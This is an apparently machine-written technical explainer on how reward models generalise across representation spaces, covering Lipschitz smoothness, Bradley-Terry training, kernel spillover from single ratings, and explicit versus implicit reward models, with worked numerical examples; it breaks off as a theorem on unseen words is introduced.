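# When Similar Representations Lead to Similar Learned Values: How Reward Models Generalise Across Embedding Spaces

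## The claim that nearby representations get similar values

A reward model takes in a piece of text, or some other input, and returns a number meant to measure how good it is. Developers train reward models on human judgements, then use them to steer the training of a language model, pick the best of several answers, or filter a large pool of answers for good ones, all at a scale human raters could not match. Each use requires the model to generalise, or extend those judgements to inputs that nobody has rated. On a common account, it does this by giving similar scores to inputs that it represents in similar ways.

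Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol an adult can take. A language model answers that an adult should take no more than 4 grams in 24 hours, and a human rater approves. A reward model trained on that judgement then scores three responses that the rater never saw. One is a paraphrase, "The daily limit for adults is 4 grams." Another repeats the approved sentence with 40 in place of 4. The third answers a different user's question about how to mend a bicycle puncture. The paraphrase should score about as well as the original. The response with 40 grams should score far lower, although it differs from the original by a single character. The rater's approval should have hardly any effect on the bicycle response's score.

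### From a response to a score

A reward model works in two steps. First, an encoder, usually a language model already trained on a large body of text, turns the prompt and response together into a list of numbers called a representation, or embedding. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual choice of representation, which is the encoder's internal vector at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the text. This vector typically holds thousands of numbers, so each response becomes a point in a space with that many dimensions, called the representation space or latent space.

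The head then turns the point into a score. In the standard design, the head is a single linear layer, which multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) write the score as an inner product, r = u · h, where h is the representation and u is the list of weights.

Whether two responses are near each other depends on how nearness is measured. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It depends only on the angle between the vectors and ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The two measures can disagree. For example, the points (1, 0) and (10, 0) have a cosine similarity of 1, the maximum, but a Euclidean distance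 of 9.

Neither measure takes the head into account. The table below shows invented two-number representations of the four responses and their scores under two different heads.

| Response | Representation | Distance from the approved response | Score with weights (0, 20) | Score with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved: 4 grams | (4, 3) | 0 | 60 | 4 |
| Paraphrase | (4.1, 3) | 0.1 | 60 | 4.1 |
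| False number: 40 grams | (4, 2.9) | 0.1 | 58 | 4 |
| Bicycle puncture | (−6, 3) | 10 | 60 | −6 |

The paraphrase and the false number are equally far from the approved response. With weights (0, 20), the paraphrase gets the same score as the approved response and the false number scores two points lower, but with weights (1, 0) the false number also matches the approved response. The difference between two scores is u · (h − h′), so only the part of a displacement that runs along the head's weights affects the score. The bicycle response is a hundred times as far away as the false number, yet with weights (0, 20) it gets exactly the same score as the approved response, because its displacement is entirely in a direction with zero weight. Larger weights turn the same small distance into a larger gap in score, and a limit on how large that gap can get for a given distance is called a Lipschitz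 condition.

The word "value" means something other than a score in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The immediate reward is what the program receives at one step, while the state value is the total reward it can expect from a state onwards, with later rewards counting for less. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the discounted sum as r(t+1) + γ r(t+2) + γ² r(t+3) and so on, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Suppose neither of two positions in a game gives a reward on the next move, but one leads to a reward of 10 on the third move and the other leads to none. With γ at 0.9, their state values are 8.1 and 0, although their immediate rewards are the same. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, makes the same distinction for language models, where a reward model grades a whole answer and a value function estimates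 how much reward remains from a given point. Developers also speak of giving a language model values such as honesty, and the term "trained value" distinguishes that sense from the other two.

### Learning scores from comparisons

Raters seldom score responses numerically, since they find it easier to choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and usually do so more reliably. Each choice produces a preference pair, made up of a chosen response and a rejected one. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The rater chooses a sentence about the scattering of short wavelengths over one that attributes the colour to light, the atmosphere "and stuff". The rejected sentence is vague but not false. A preference pair records only which response is better, so it doesn't show whether either response is good.

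The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams, connects such choices to scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function of the score gap. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The two-point gap in the table between the false number and the approved response therefore corresponds to a predicted 88% chance that a rater would prefer the true version.

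Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out the assumptions this formula requires in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Every response has a fixed underlying score. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each score and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution, the bell-like curve that yields the formula above. Under these assumptions, a probability of 0.73 means that 73% of annotators would choose A. If the differences followed a Gaussian distribution instead, the result would be the Thurstone model, which is slightly different.

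Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scores that choice 1 point higher than the alternative, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower.

The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change any probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states this as a proposition and concludes that a reward model is not an absolute measuring device. The constant doesn't affect a choice among answers to one question. As Modrzejewski and Radzikowski explain in *Poolwise* (2026), it can matter a good deal when a developer pools answers to many questions and keeps the highest-scoring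 ones, because a constant added to one prompt's scores can lift all of its answers above those to another prompt. So if a head gives 60 to both the paracetamol answer and the bicycle answer, the two aren't necessarily equally good. If every pair in the training data shares a prompt, no rating bears on that comparison, and the result depends on the network's design and starting weights. Raters could compare answers to different questions, and Sun and colleagues note that the mathematics allows it, but raters usually compare answers to the same question.

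Reward modelling usually has too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for each response without using representations. The original Bradley-Terry model estimates a separate score for each contestant, which works when contestants meet often. Sun and colleagues give the example of a chatbot arena, where people vote between the answers of two language models. There, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. In reward modelling, every response is a contestant and typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons. Estimating separate scores requires a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N. For 100,000 responses, that formula, taken at face value, gives about a million comparisons, but only 50,000 would be available.

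Even a million ratings would cover only the responses in the data set. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible responses of twenty tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far more sensible ones than people could rate. Sports analysts have the same problem with a new team that has played no matches, so they predict its strength from features such as its players or its funding. A reward model predicts a response's score from the features in its representation. Developers can't avoid generalisation, because even giving every unfamiliar response a default score of 0 would be a poor form of it.

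### Four claims behind one sentence

"Nearby representations get similar values" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

- Smoothness: a given model assigns similar scores to inputs whose representations are close.
- Correctness: those similar scores are right, because the inputs really are about equally good.
- Spillover: training on one input moves the scores of its neighbours.
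- Agreement: two learners with similar representations come to similar values.

A smooth reward model can still be wrong. A model that gives every response a score of 7 is as smooth as possible, but useless. The head with weights (1, 0) is a less extreme example. It gives the 4-gram and 40-gram answers the same score, as one would expect from a smooth model when two points are only 0.1 apart, but the 40-gram answer could kill someone. For a smooth model to be correct, quality itself has to change gradually across the representation space. That depends on the encoder and the facts about paracetamol, and no property of the head can guarantee it. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural-network reward model's predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, but they assume that the true probabilities vary smoothly over the embedding. Where a safe answer and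 a dangerous one are very close together, a correct model's score has to change steeply between them.

Smoothness also doesn't determine spillover, because it describes a model's scores at one moment, while spillover is how an update changes them. Suppose a program stores the scores of the four responses in a list, as 60, 60, 58 and 60. The head with weights (0, 20) produces the same scores, so the two programs are equally smooth on these responses. If training raises the approved response's score by one point, the stored list changes only that entry, to 61. For the linear head with a fixed encoder, the simplest training step adds a small multiple of the approved response's representation to the weights. Adding 0.04 times (4, 3) produces the one-point increase, but it also raises the paraphrase by 1.02 points and lowers the bicycle response by 0.60. The response with 40 grams gains 0.99,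 nearly as much as the true sentence that the rater approved.

Training on preference pairs is different because each step depends on the difference between two representations. Razin and colleagues show that, with the encoder fixed, a third response gains reward when its representation aligns more closely with that of the chosen response than with that of the rejected one. Predicting a gain therefore requires knowing the rejected response as well as the chosen one. Spillover is also part of the idea that a smooth reward model in the human brain spreads approval from one concept to its neighbours, and of the idea that training a language model to be honest also shifts the trained values near honesty.

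Agreement compares two learners, so we need a way to judge whether their representations are similar. We can test whether pairs of inputs that lie close together for one learner also lie close together for the other. This is more useful than comparing their vectors number by number, because each encoder has its own axes. Rotating all of a model's representations and its head's weights in the same way would change those numbers but leave every score unchanged.

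Two reward models can match perfectly on that test and still score responses differently. Suppose two companies build reward models on the same frozen encoder, so their representations are identical, and one direction in the space tracks the length of an answer. The first company's raters like short answers, while the second's like thorough ones, so training gives that direction a weight of −1 in the first model's head and +1 in the second's. Both models are equally smooth, and each may predict its own raters' preferences correctly. But when two responses differ only in length, the models rank them in opposite orders.

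## What smoothness does and does not guarantee

A Lipschitz condition limits how far a score can change over a given distance, but it leaves open whether the score rises or falls. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, define the Lipschitz constant K of a function as the largest ratio, over all pairs of inputs, of the distance between the outputs to the distance between the inputs. For a score r and two representations h and h′, this means that

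|r(h) − r(h′)| ≤ K ‖h − h′‖

where the double bars stand for Euclidean length. With K = 5, two responses whose representations are 0.2 apart can differ by at most 1 point. A function with a sudden jump has no finite K, because the ratio grows without limit as two points close in on the jump from either side.

### The bound for a linear head

For a linear head with weights u, the constant follows from the formula for the score gap:

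r(h) − r(h′) = u · (h − h′) = ‖u‖ ‖h − h′‖ cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the weights and the displacement from h′ to h. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the gap in score can't exceed ‖u‖ times the distance between h and h′. A displacement along u reaches that limit, so the head's Lipschitz constant K is the length of its weight vector. Every linear head is therefore Lipschitz continuous, and how smooth it is depends on the size of K.

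Suppose a head has the weight vector (5, 0), which has length 5, and three responses have representations A = (1, 2), B = (1.2, 2) and C = (1, 3.5).

| Pair | Displacement | Distance | Cosine similarity | Largest gap the bound allows | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.997 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0.983 | 7.5 | 0 |

B is closer to A than C is, but its score differs more from A's. B is very close to A on both measures and scores 6 to A's 5, a gap large enough for the Bradley-Terry model to predict that 73% of raters would prefer B to A. C is more than seven times as far from A as B is, yet it has the same score as A.

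The bound is usually much looser in a high-dimensional space. In 4,096 dimensions, a common size for these representations, the cosine between the head's weights and a displacement in a random direction is typically about 1/64, so the resulting gap is about 1/64 of what the bound allows. Displacements between real responses aren't random, though, because developers usually train the encoder and the head together, which can push good and bad responses apart along the direction of the head's weights.

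### From the text to the score

The head's constant covers only the second step of a reward model. The encoder has its own constant, and Asadi and colleagues prove that when one function feeds into another, the constant of the combined function is at most the product of the two. If changing one character moves the representation by at most 0.1 and the head's constant is 20, the score moves by at most 2 points, which is how far the extra zero in the paracetamol dose moved it.

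The product can also be larger than the score's actual maximum rate of change. Suppose an encoder stretches its input tenfold along the second axis and leaves the first unchanged, so its constant is 10. If the head has weights (5, 0), its constant is 5 and the product is 50. But the head gives the stretched axis zero weight, so the score never changes by more than 5 points per unit of input.

The head's Lipschitz constant also means little by itself, because it depends on the scale of the representations. If we multiply every representation by 10 and divide the head's weights by 10, every score stays the same. A constant of 5 would fall to 0.5, but only because the distances between representations are ten times as long.

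A single pair can also determine the constant K. If a million pairs have a ratio of 1 and one pair has a ratio of 100, K is 100, and the bound is a hundred times too loose for the other million. A worst-case guarantee has to cover every pair, but this makes K a poor description of the typical pair.

### Lowering the constant

Developers can limit a reward model's Lipschitz constant during training. Spectral normalisation limits it layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and the matrix's largest singular value is the maximum factor by which it can lengthen any vector. Dividing the matrix by that value caps the layer's constant at 1. If the functions between the layers have slopes no steeper than 1, as the common ones do, the whole stack also has a constant of at most 1. A gradient penalty instead measures how steeply the score changes around some sample inputs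 at each training step, and adds to the training loss where the slope is too high. This restricts the model less than a hard cap does, but it controls the slope only at the sampled points.

For a linear head with one output, spectral normalisation divides the weights by their length. The weights (5, 0) become (1, 0), and the gap between A and B shrinks from 1 to 0.2. The head still ranks B above A, but the predicted preference falls from 73% to 55%. The paracetamol head's weights shrink from (0, 20) to (0, 1), and the predicted preference for 4 grams over 40 grams drops from 88% to about 52%. Capping the Lipschitz constant therefore shrinks important differences as well as unimportant ones. An encoder with no cap of its own could compensate by moving the two doses twenty times further apart. A more selective approach is to penalise the model only when it gives different scores to paraphrases.

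The argument for a low constant is stronger where errors build up. Asadi and colleagues study programs that predict the next state of an environment, then use that prediction to predict the state after it. If each prediction is off by at most Δ, the error after n steps is at most Δ(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹), where K is the smaller of the constants of the program and of the real environment. They derive a similar limit for errors in state values. Over ten steps, a K of 2 allows an error of 1,023Δ, while a K of 0.5 keeps it below 2Δ. A reward model that scores a finished response once doesn't feed its output back in, so this is a weak reason to lower its head's constant.

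### Measured constants for image scores

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning*, measured how steeply four reward functions change in practice. Diffusion models produce an image by removing noise from a latent representation over a series of steps. The researchers wanted to score the draft image at every step, but decoding each latent into a picture is slow. So they scored three steps per image and estimated each remaining score as an average of those three, giving more weight to steps whose latents were more similar to the one being estimated. This estimate makes sense only if scores change gradually across the latent space.

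To check this, they ran SD-Turbo, a fast image generator, and compared 156,800 pairs of steps. For each pair they rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and divided the change in score by the distance between the latents.

| Reward function | Median ratio | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 0.000206 | 0.000981 | 0.002536 |
| ImageReward | 0.000111 | 0.000940 | 0.002461 |
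| HPSv2 | 0.000155 | 0.000725 | 0.002483 |
| PickScore | 0.000191 | 0.000870 | 0.001809 |

The maxima are 9 to 22 times the medians, so the reward changes far less steeply across a typical pair than across the worst one. Zhang and colleagues describe the maxima as consistently small and conclude that Lipschitz continuity is a universal property of reward functions in the latent spaces of diffusion models.

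But a constant of 0.0025 gives a tight bound only over short distances. At a distance of 1, this constant, the largest, allows a change of 0.25 per cent of the scale. At a distance of 100 it allows 25 per cent, and beyond 394 it allows any change at all. Latents can easily be far apart because they hold so many numbers. Stable Diffusion models usually represent an image of 512 by 512 pixels with 16,384 numbers, and two such latents that differ by 1 in every number are 128 apart. At that distance the maximum for Aesthetic Score allows a change of 0.32, while the median ratio gives a change of 0.026.

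Whether a change of 0.32 is large depends on how widely the scores vary. For 128 images that SD-Turbo made in one step, the aesthetic scores had a mean of 6.08 and a standard deviation of 0.36. If the scale from 0 to 1 covers ten points of raw score, 0.32 is 3.2 points, or about nine standard deviations. If it covers only the range expected in such a sample, roughly two points, 0.32 is nearly two standard deviations. In both cases, the bound would allow an ordinary image and an excellent one to be at a distance of 128 from each other. The median ratio gives a change of less than one standard deviation in both cases, so the evidence for smoothness here comes from the typical pairs, not the constant.

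The pairs were also an easy test, because each consisted of successive drafts of one image, from the same run and prompt. The measurements don't cover pairs of different images. Any finite set of distinct points has a largest ratio, but a pair outside the sample could have a larger one. The four maxima are unsurprisingly similar, because all four functions share the same scale and the same distances.

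The training results are better evidence that the assumption is useful. With Aesthetic Score as the reward, a model trained on the estimated scores improved faster than one trained on the real score at every step. Zhang and colleagues suggest that averaging removed noise from the individual scores. The faster improvement doesn't show that the estimates were accurate, since perfectly accurate estimates would have matched the real scores and done no better.

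### Distance and score gap in language reward models

For text, *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (Li, Fu and Guo, 2026) measured how closely the distance between two responses, in the usual last-token representation, tracks the gap between their scores. The correlation was 0.873 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, 0.861 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and 0.712 for Eurus-RM-7B. If these are ordinary linear correlations, distance accounts for about three quarters of the variation in score gaps in the two Skywork models and about half in Eurus.

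A linear head does not guarantee that larger distances between embeddings correlate with larger reward gaps. Among the three pairs that A, B and C form, for example, the correlation is −0.49. A high correlation suggests that displacements between real responses tend to make a similar angle with the head's weights, as expected if training arranged the space around preference. If the calculation pooled pairs from many prompts, some of the correlation may also come from prompts whose answers vary more in every respect, since these would contribute both longer distances and larger gaps.

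Li and colleagues use the distances to adjust scores before training a language model on them. The language model writes eight responses to a prompt, and each pair gets a weight K = exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between them and σ is the median distance in the group. (This K is a kernel, not a Lipschitz constant.) The adjustment keeps scores close to the originals but penalises differences in score between responses with a high K. With only two responses, it divides the gap between their scores by 1 + 2λK, where λ sets the strength of the smoothing.

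The adjustment raised the win rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 51.5% to 57.8% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts on which a judge model compares answers with GPT-4's. Pulling all eight scores towards their average gave only 51.0%. Shuffling the representations among the responses made the results worse than no adjustment, and using the language model's own representations instead of the reward model's helped less. So the reward model's space seems to hold information about preference beyond general similarity of meaning. The gain was smaller with Eurus, at 2.9 points, which fits its lower correlation, but three reward models are too few to establish a trend.

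Individual neighbours look less orderly than the correlations. Li and colleagues print four responses, each with its nearest neighbour in the group:

| Prompt | Distance | Score | Neighbour's score | Gap divided by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain waves and learning | 0.058 | 1.760 | 1.577 | 3.2 |
| Table of sums from 1 to 5 | 0.039 | 1.400 | 1.322 | 2.0 |
| Founders' well-being | 0.031 | 0.874 | 1.701 | 27 |
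| Story about illusions | 0.068 | 0.763 | 1.296 | 7.8 |

The closest pair has the largest gap. Li and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate their corrections, so the cases aren't typical, but a single pair is enough to show that the head's constant is at least 27. We can also work out σ, and therefore the typical distance, from the published weights. The median distances in the four groups are between 0.04 and 0.13, so a constant of 27 allows gaps of about 1.1 to 3.6 between typical pairs, more than any gap in the table. The nearest neighbours are only relatively close, since each is between 45% and 75% as far away as the median pair in its group.

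The table of sums is a real example of scores that are smooth but wrong. The task was to give the running totals of the numbers from 1 to 5. One response puts 15 in every row, while its neighbour gives the correct 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, yet the wrong table scores 0.078 higher. If these were the only two responses, smoothing at the strength used here would shrink the gap to 0.028 and leave the wrong table ahead. In the full group of eight, smoothing lowered the wrong table's score to 1.361.

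Smoothing brings neighbours' scores closer together without determining which score was right. In the case about founders' well-being, it raised the lower score from 0.874 to 1.474. Li and colleagues treat this as correcting an underrated answer, because the answer closely resembles its high-scoring neighbour. But that reasoning relies on the same assumption as the adjustment, that similar answers deserve similar scores.

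### Why equal scores don't imply nearness

A Lipschitz bound guarantees that answers close together in embedding space get similar scores, but answers with similar scores can still be far apart. This is true even for a linear head, which gave the distant bicycle answer the same score as the approved answer. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the points that a linear head scores equally fill a flat region of 4,095 dimensions.

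Li and colleagues start from the problem that a reward model can give nearly equal scores to opposite responses even though its representations clearly separate them. When they linked responses with similar scores instead of similar representations, the results were about the same as with no adjustment.

Hoppe, Akkerman and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Grid*, nevertheless propose a condition that includes the converse. They study reinforcement learning with up to 10³⁶ possible actions, far too many to try one by one. Their program picks a promising point in a continuous space, samples actions near it, and chooses the one with the highest estimated action value, Q, which is the total reward to expect after taking that action. In an appendix, they suggest that an embedding φ of the actions can aim to approximate a two-sided, or bi-Lipschitz, bound:

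L₁ ‖φ(a) − φ(a′)‖ ≤ |Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)| ≤ L₂ ‖φ(a) − φ(a′)‖

The right-hand side is the ordinary Lipschitz condition. The left-hand side, with L₁ above zero, requires any two actions that are far apart to have different values. Two delivery plans that cost the same would therefore need identical embeddings, even if one saves fuel and the other saves wages.

No continuous scoring function, however many layers it has, can meet this condition in a continuous space with two or more dimensions. Two separate paths can connect any two points with different scores. The score must pass through the value halfway between their scores on each path, so two different points share that value and the left-hand side fails. On a single line there is no second path, so the bound can hold. For instance, if the only choice were a price, and profit rose steadily with it, similar profits would imply similar prices.

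Hoppe and colleagues work mainly with discrete actions. If there are finitely many actions and no two have the same value, some positive L₁ exists, but it has to be tiny. Suppose an action sets each of ten dials to one of ten positions, which makes ten billion possible actions, all at least 1 apart. The left-hand side then requires every two values to differ by at least L₁, so the highest and lowest values differ by at least about ten billion times L₁. The right-hand side limits that difference to L₂ times the greatest distance between two actions, which is about 28.5. L₁ can therefore be no more than about three billionths of L₂, and a bound that weak gives almost no information about how far apart two actions with similar values are.

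Hoppe and colleagues' method doesn't depend on the two-sided bound. Its formal guarantees assume only that nearby actions have similar values, and cover only tasks where the order of the actions is meaningful, such as scheduling. They acknowledge that one of their test tasks, recommending films from a catalogue of 343, doesn't satisfy even that assumption. The method still reached a median peak reward of 1,942 on that task, against 784 for an earlier method that also searches among neighbouring actions.

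## How one rating changes the scores of other responses

Training a reward model on one preference pair also changes its scores for responses that no rater has compared. If we keep the encoder fixed and train only a linear head, we can calculate each change exactly.

### One training step

Let h⁺ be the representation of the chosen response, h⁻ that of the rejected one, and p the probability that the model currently gives to the rater's choice. The penalty for the pair is −ln p. Gradient descent moves the head's weights u a short way in the direction that reduces this penalty fastest. The slope of the penalty with respect to the score gap is −(1 − p), and the slope of the gap with respect to the weights is h⁺ − h⁻. A step of size η therefore changes the weights by

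Δu = η (1 − p)(h⁺ − h⁻)

Any other response, with representation h, has the score u · h, so its score changes by

Δr = η (1 − p) h · (h⁺ − h⁻)

Razin and colleagues derive the same formula. The factor 1 − p is 0.95 if the model scored the rejected response 3 points above the chosen one, and 0.05 if it scored the chosen response 3 points higher. At that margin, a rating that contradicts the model's ranking moves every score about 20 times as far as one that confirms it.

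Suppose the step size is 1 and the head's weights all start at zero, so p is 0.5. The chosen response has the representation (1, 2) and the rejected one has (0, 2). Their difference is (1, 0), so the weights become (0.5, 0).

| Response | Cosine similarity to the chosen response | Distance from the chosen response | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen (1, 2) | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Rejected (0, 2) | 0.89 | 1 | 0 |
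| Unrated (1, 0) | 0.45 | 2 | +0.5 |
| Unrated (−1, 2) | 0.60 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Unrated (3, −1) | 0.14 | 3.6 | +1.5 |

The response at (1, 0) gains as much as the chosen response, although their cosine similarity is only 0.45. A response at (0, 2) gains nothing, despite a cosine similarity of 0.89. The response at (3, −1) is the furthest from the chosen response and gains three times as much. The two rated responses have the same second coordinate, so comparing them gives no information about that coordinate and the update leaves its weight unchanged. How much any other response gains or loses depends on the dot product of its embedding with the difference between the two rated embeddings, so being close to the chosen response doesn't guarantee a gain.

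A rating also changes the gap between the scores of two unrated responses a and b by η(1 − p)(a − b) · (h⁺ − h⁻). It therefore raises a relative to b if the displacement a − b points in a similar direction to h⁺ − h⁻. If a rater prefers a polite answer about tax to a curt one, the update can raise polite answers about gardening above curt ones. This holds however far apart the encoder places the two subjects, as long as it represents politeness by roughly the same displacement in both.

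Responses that are close together take many steps to separate, because each step widens the gap between the two rated responses' scores by η(1 − p) times the square of the distance between them. The answers with 4 and 40 grams of paracetamol were 0.1 apart, at (4, 3) and (4, 2.9). Starting from zero with a step size of 1, a head needs about 840 steps on that pair to open a gap of 2 points, whereas the pair in the table needs 8. By then the head's weights are about (0, 20), and the bicycle answer's score has risen from 0 to 60 without anybody rating it, only because its second coordinate is 3. An answer at (4, 2) would score 20 points less than the bicycle answer, and the model's predicted probability that the bicycle answer is better would be almost 1. Training the head to separate the two doses has also created very large score differences between other answers that are further apart along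 the same direction.

Training on many pairs reduces this effect, since other ratings can move the weights back. Developers commonly use the Adam optimiser, which rescales the step for each weight, so real updates don't follow the formula exactly. But a fixed encoder is a realistic assumption for some systems. The reward model in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), for instance, has a head with about 512 parameters on top of a frozen language model.

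### How far a rating reaches

The dot product in the update is one example of a kernel, a function that says how far learning about one input changes the prediction for another. With a general kernel k, the step becomes

Δr(x) = η (1 − p)[k(x, x⁺) − k(x, x⁻)]

where x⁺ and x⁻ are the chosen and rejected responses. The best-known alternative to the dot product is the radial basis function kernel, k = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), in which d is the distance between two representations and ℓ is the length scale. Li and colleagues' smoothing weights had this form. The kernel equals 1 at a distance of zero, 0.61 at one length scale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three.

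Kernel regression applies the idea to numerical ratings. Its simplest version predicts a response's score by averaging the known scores, weighted by the kernel. If one response with a score of 8 is one length scale away and another with a score of 2 is two length scales away, the predicted score is 6.9.

For preference pairs, the length scale determines how much other responses gain relative to the chosen one. In the example above, the response at (1, 0) gains 80% as much as the chosen one if the length scale is 3, 14% as much if it is 1, and practically nothing if it is 0.3. The response at (3, −1) gained three times as much as the chosen one under the linear head, but with a length scale of 1 it gains less than half a per cent as much. The rejected response now loses exactly as much as the chosen one gains.

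A short length scale stops the paracetamol rating from affecting the bicycle answer's score, but it can't by itself make the rating affect the paraphrase and the false number differently, because both are 0.1 from the approved answer. If a rater gave the approved answer a high mark, both scores would rise equally. Comparing the 4-gram and 40-gram answers directly works better. With a length scale of 0.1, a training step on that pair lowers the false answer's score and raises the paraphrase's score by 61% of the approved answer's gain, while the bicycle answer's score doesn't change. A modeller can also use a short length scale for the dose and a long one for the wording, provided the representation has separate directions for them.

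Chu and Ghahramani proposed Gaussian-process preference learning in 2005. It treats the whole scoring function as unknown. Before any ratings, each response's score has a Gaussian distribution, usually with a mean of zero, and the kernel gives the covariance between the scores of any two responses. According to *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (2019), the choice of kernel and its settings controls the function's shape and smoothness. If we learned that one response's score was exactly 1, our best estimate for a response one length scale away would rise from 0 to 0.61.

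A comparison gives less direct evidence, since it only suggests which of two scores is higher. The method assumes that Gaussian noise affects each judgement, as in the Thurstone model, and combines the evidence with the prior by Bayes' rule. The posterior is no longer Gaussian. *DT-PBO* (2025) describes one remedy, the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable scoring function and fits a Gaussian around it. That function is a weighted sum of k(x, x⁺) − k(x, x⁻) over all the rated pairs, and the same kernel differences appear in a single gradient step.

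*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) recasts the problem as classifying pairs and defines a kernel between one pair and another. For the pairs (a, b) and (c, d), it is

k(a, c) − k(a, d) − k(b, c) + k(b, d)

Swapping a and b reverses the sign, as it should. If k is the dot product, the expression reduces to (a − b) · (c − d). This is the overlap between two displacements that extended the preference for politeness from tax to gardening.

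Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores, so *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) uses a variant of the radial basis function kernel that is equivalent to fixing the function's value at one starting point. The method uses its uncertainty estimates to choose the most informative comparison to collect next, which isn't possible with a head that outputs only a single best guess.

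### When the encoder learns too

Most reward models update the encoder as well as the head. For small steps the formula keeps its shape, but the kernel becomes the dot product of two gradients:

K(x, x′) = ∇r(x) · ∇r(x′)

Each gradient lists how sensitive a response's score is to each of the model's parameters. K is large and positive if changing the same parameters raises both scores. For a linear head on a trainable encoder, it splits into two parts:

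K(x, x′) = h · h′ + (Jᵀu) · (J′ᵀu)

J and J′ record how the two representations change as the encoder's parameters change. The first part is the dot product, and the second is the effect of the encoder's learning. The second part is zero when u is zero, so the first step in the example would change the scores by the same amounts even if the encoder were trainable. From the second step onwards, rating one response can change another's score even if their representations have a dot product of zero, because both responses share the encoder's parameters. Spillover then depends on how similar the responses' gradients are, as well as how similar their representations are.

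This gradient kernel is called the empirical neural tangent kernel, and it changes during training. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes that it stays nearly fixed in sufficiently wide networks with suitable starting weights and small learning rates. For fine-tuned language models, Ren and Sutherland found support for the weaker claim that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable. That would let us predict which responses a rating affects most, but not how much their scores change after thousands of steps. Computing the kernel also takes a lot of compute for large models. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which uses it to study why models refuse harmless requests, considers only the first token of each response and uses an approximation to save memory.

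### Explicit and implicit reward models

A linear head is one way to get a score from a language model. Another is to use the probability that the language model gives to the response:

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability of response y to prompt x, and β is a fixed positive number. π_ref is the same probability under a reference model, normally the language model before this training. Doubling a response's probability raises its score by 0.69β. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method for training language models on preference pairs, trains this score. Razin and colleagues call the version with a head an explicit reward model and the version with probabilities an implicit reward model.

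Both versions can start from the same language model and use the same data and the same Bradley-Terry penalty. But earlier researchers had found that implicit models usually rank unfamiliar responses less accurately, and Razin and colleagues tried to explain why.

A language model's unembedding matrix has one row of weights for every token in its vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the representation of the preceding text is the token's logit, a raw score that the model converts into a probability. If a response is the single word "yes", the encoder of an implicit model processes only the prompt, and the word affects the score only through its row. The encoder of an explicit model processes the prompt and the word together, so it can give "yes" and "certainly" similar representations.

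Suppose a prompt has four possible one-word answers, and a rater prefers "yes" to "no". With the encoder fixed, a small training step on the implicit model raises the logit of "yes", lowers that of "no" by the same amount, and leaves the other two logits unchanged. All four probabilities still change, because they must add up to 1.

| Answer | Probability before | Change in log-probability, per unit of logit change |
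|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.4 | +0.8 |
| certainly | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| no | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| never | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The scores of "certainly" and "never" fall by the same amount. The model therefore learns nothing from the rating about which is better, even though "certainly" means much the same as the answer the rater chose.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues show that the change in an unrated response's score is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from that response and one from a rated response. Each term multiplies the overlap between the two preceding contexts by a coefficient between −2 and 2. When the rated response is the chosen one, the coefficient is positive if the two tokens are identical. If they differ, it can be negative, most likely when each token would have been plausible in the other's place. In the table, the coefficient is 0.5 for "yes" with itself and −0.4 for "certainly"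 with "yes". Synonyms are plausible in each other's place, so training can lower the score of a response because it resembles the chosen one but uses different words. An explicit reward model with a fixed encoder has no such coefficient.

### A theorem about unseen words

Razin and colleagues prove a theorem based on the one-word example. They assume a fixed encoder, single-token training responses, a small enough learning rate, and training data that both types of model can rank perfectly. They test both types on pairs of one-token responses that never appeared in training.

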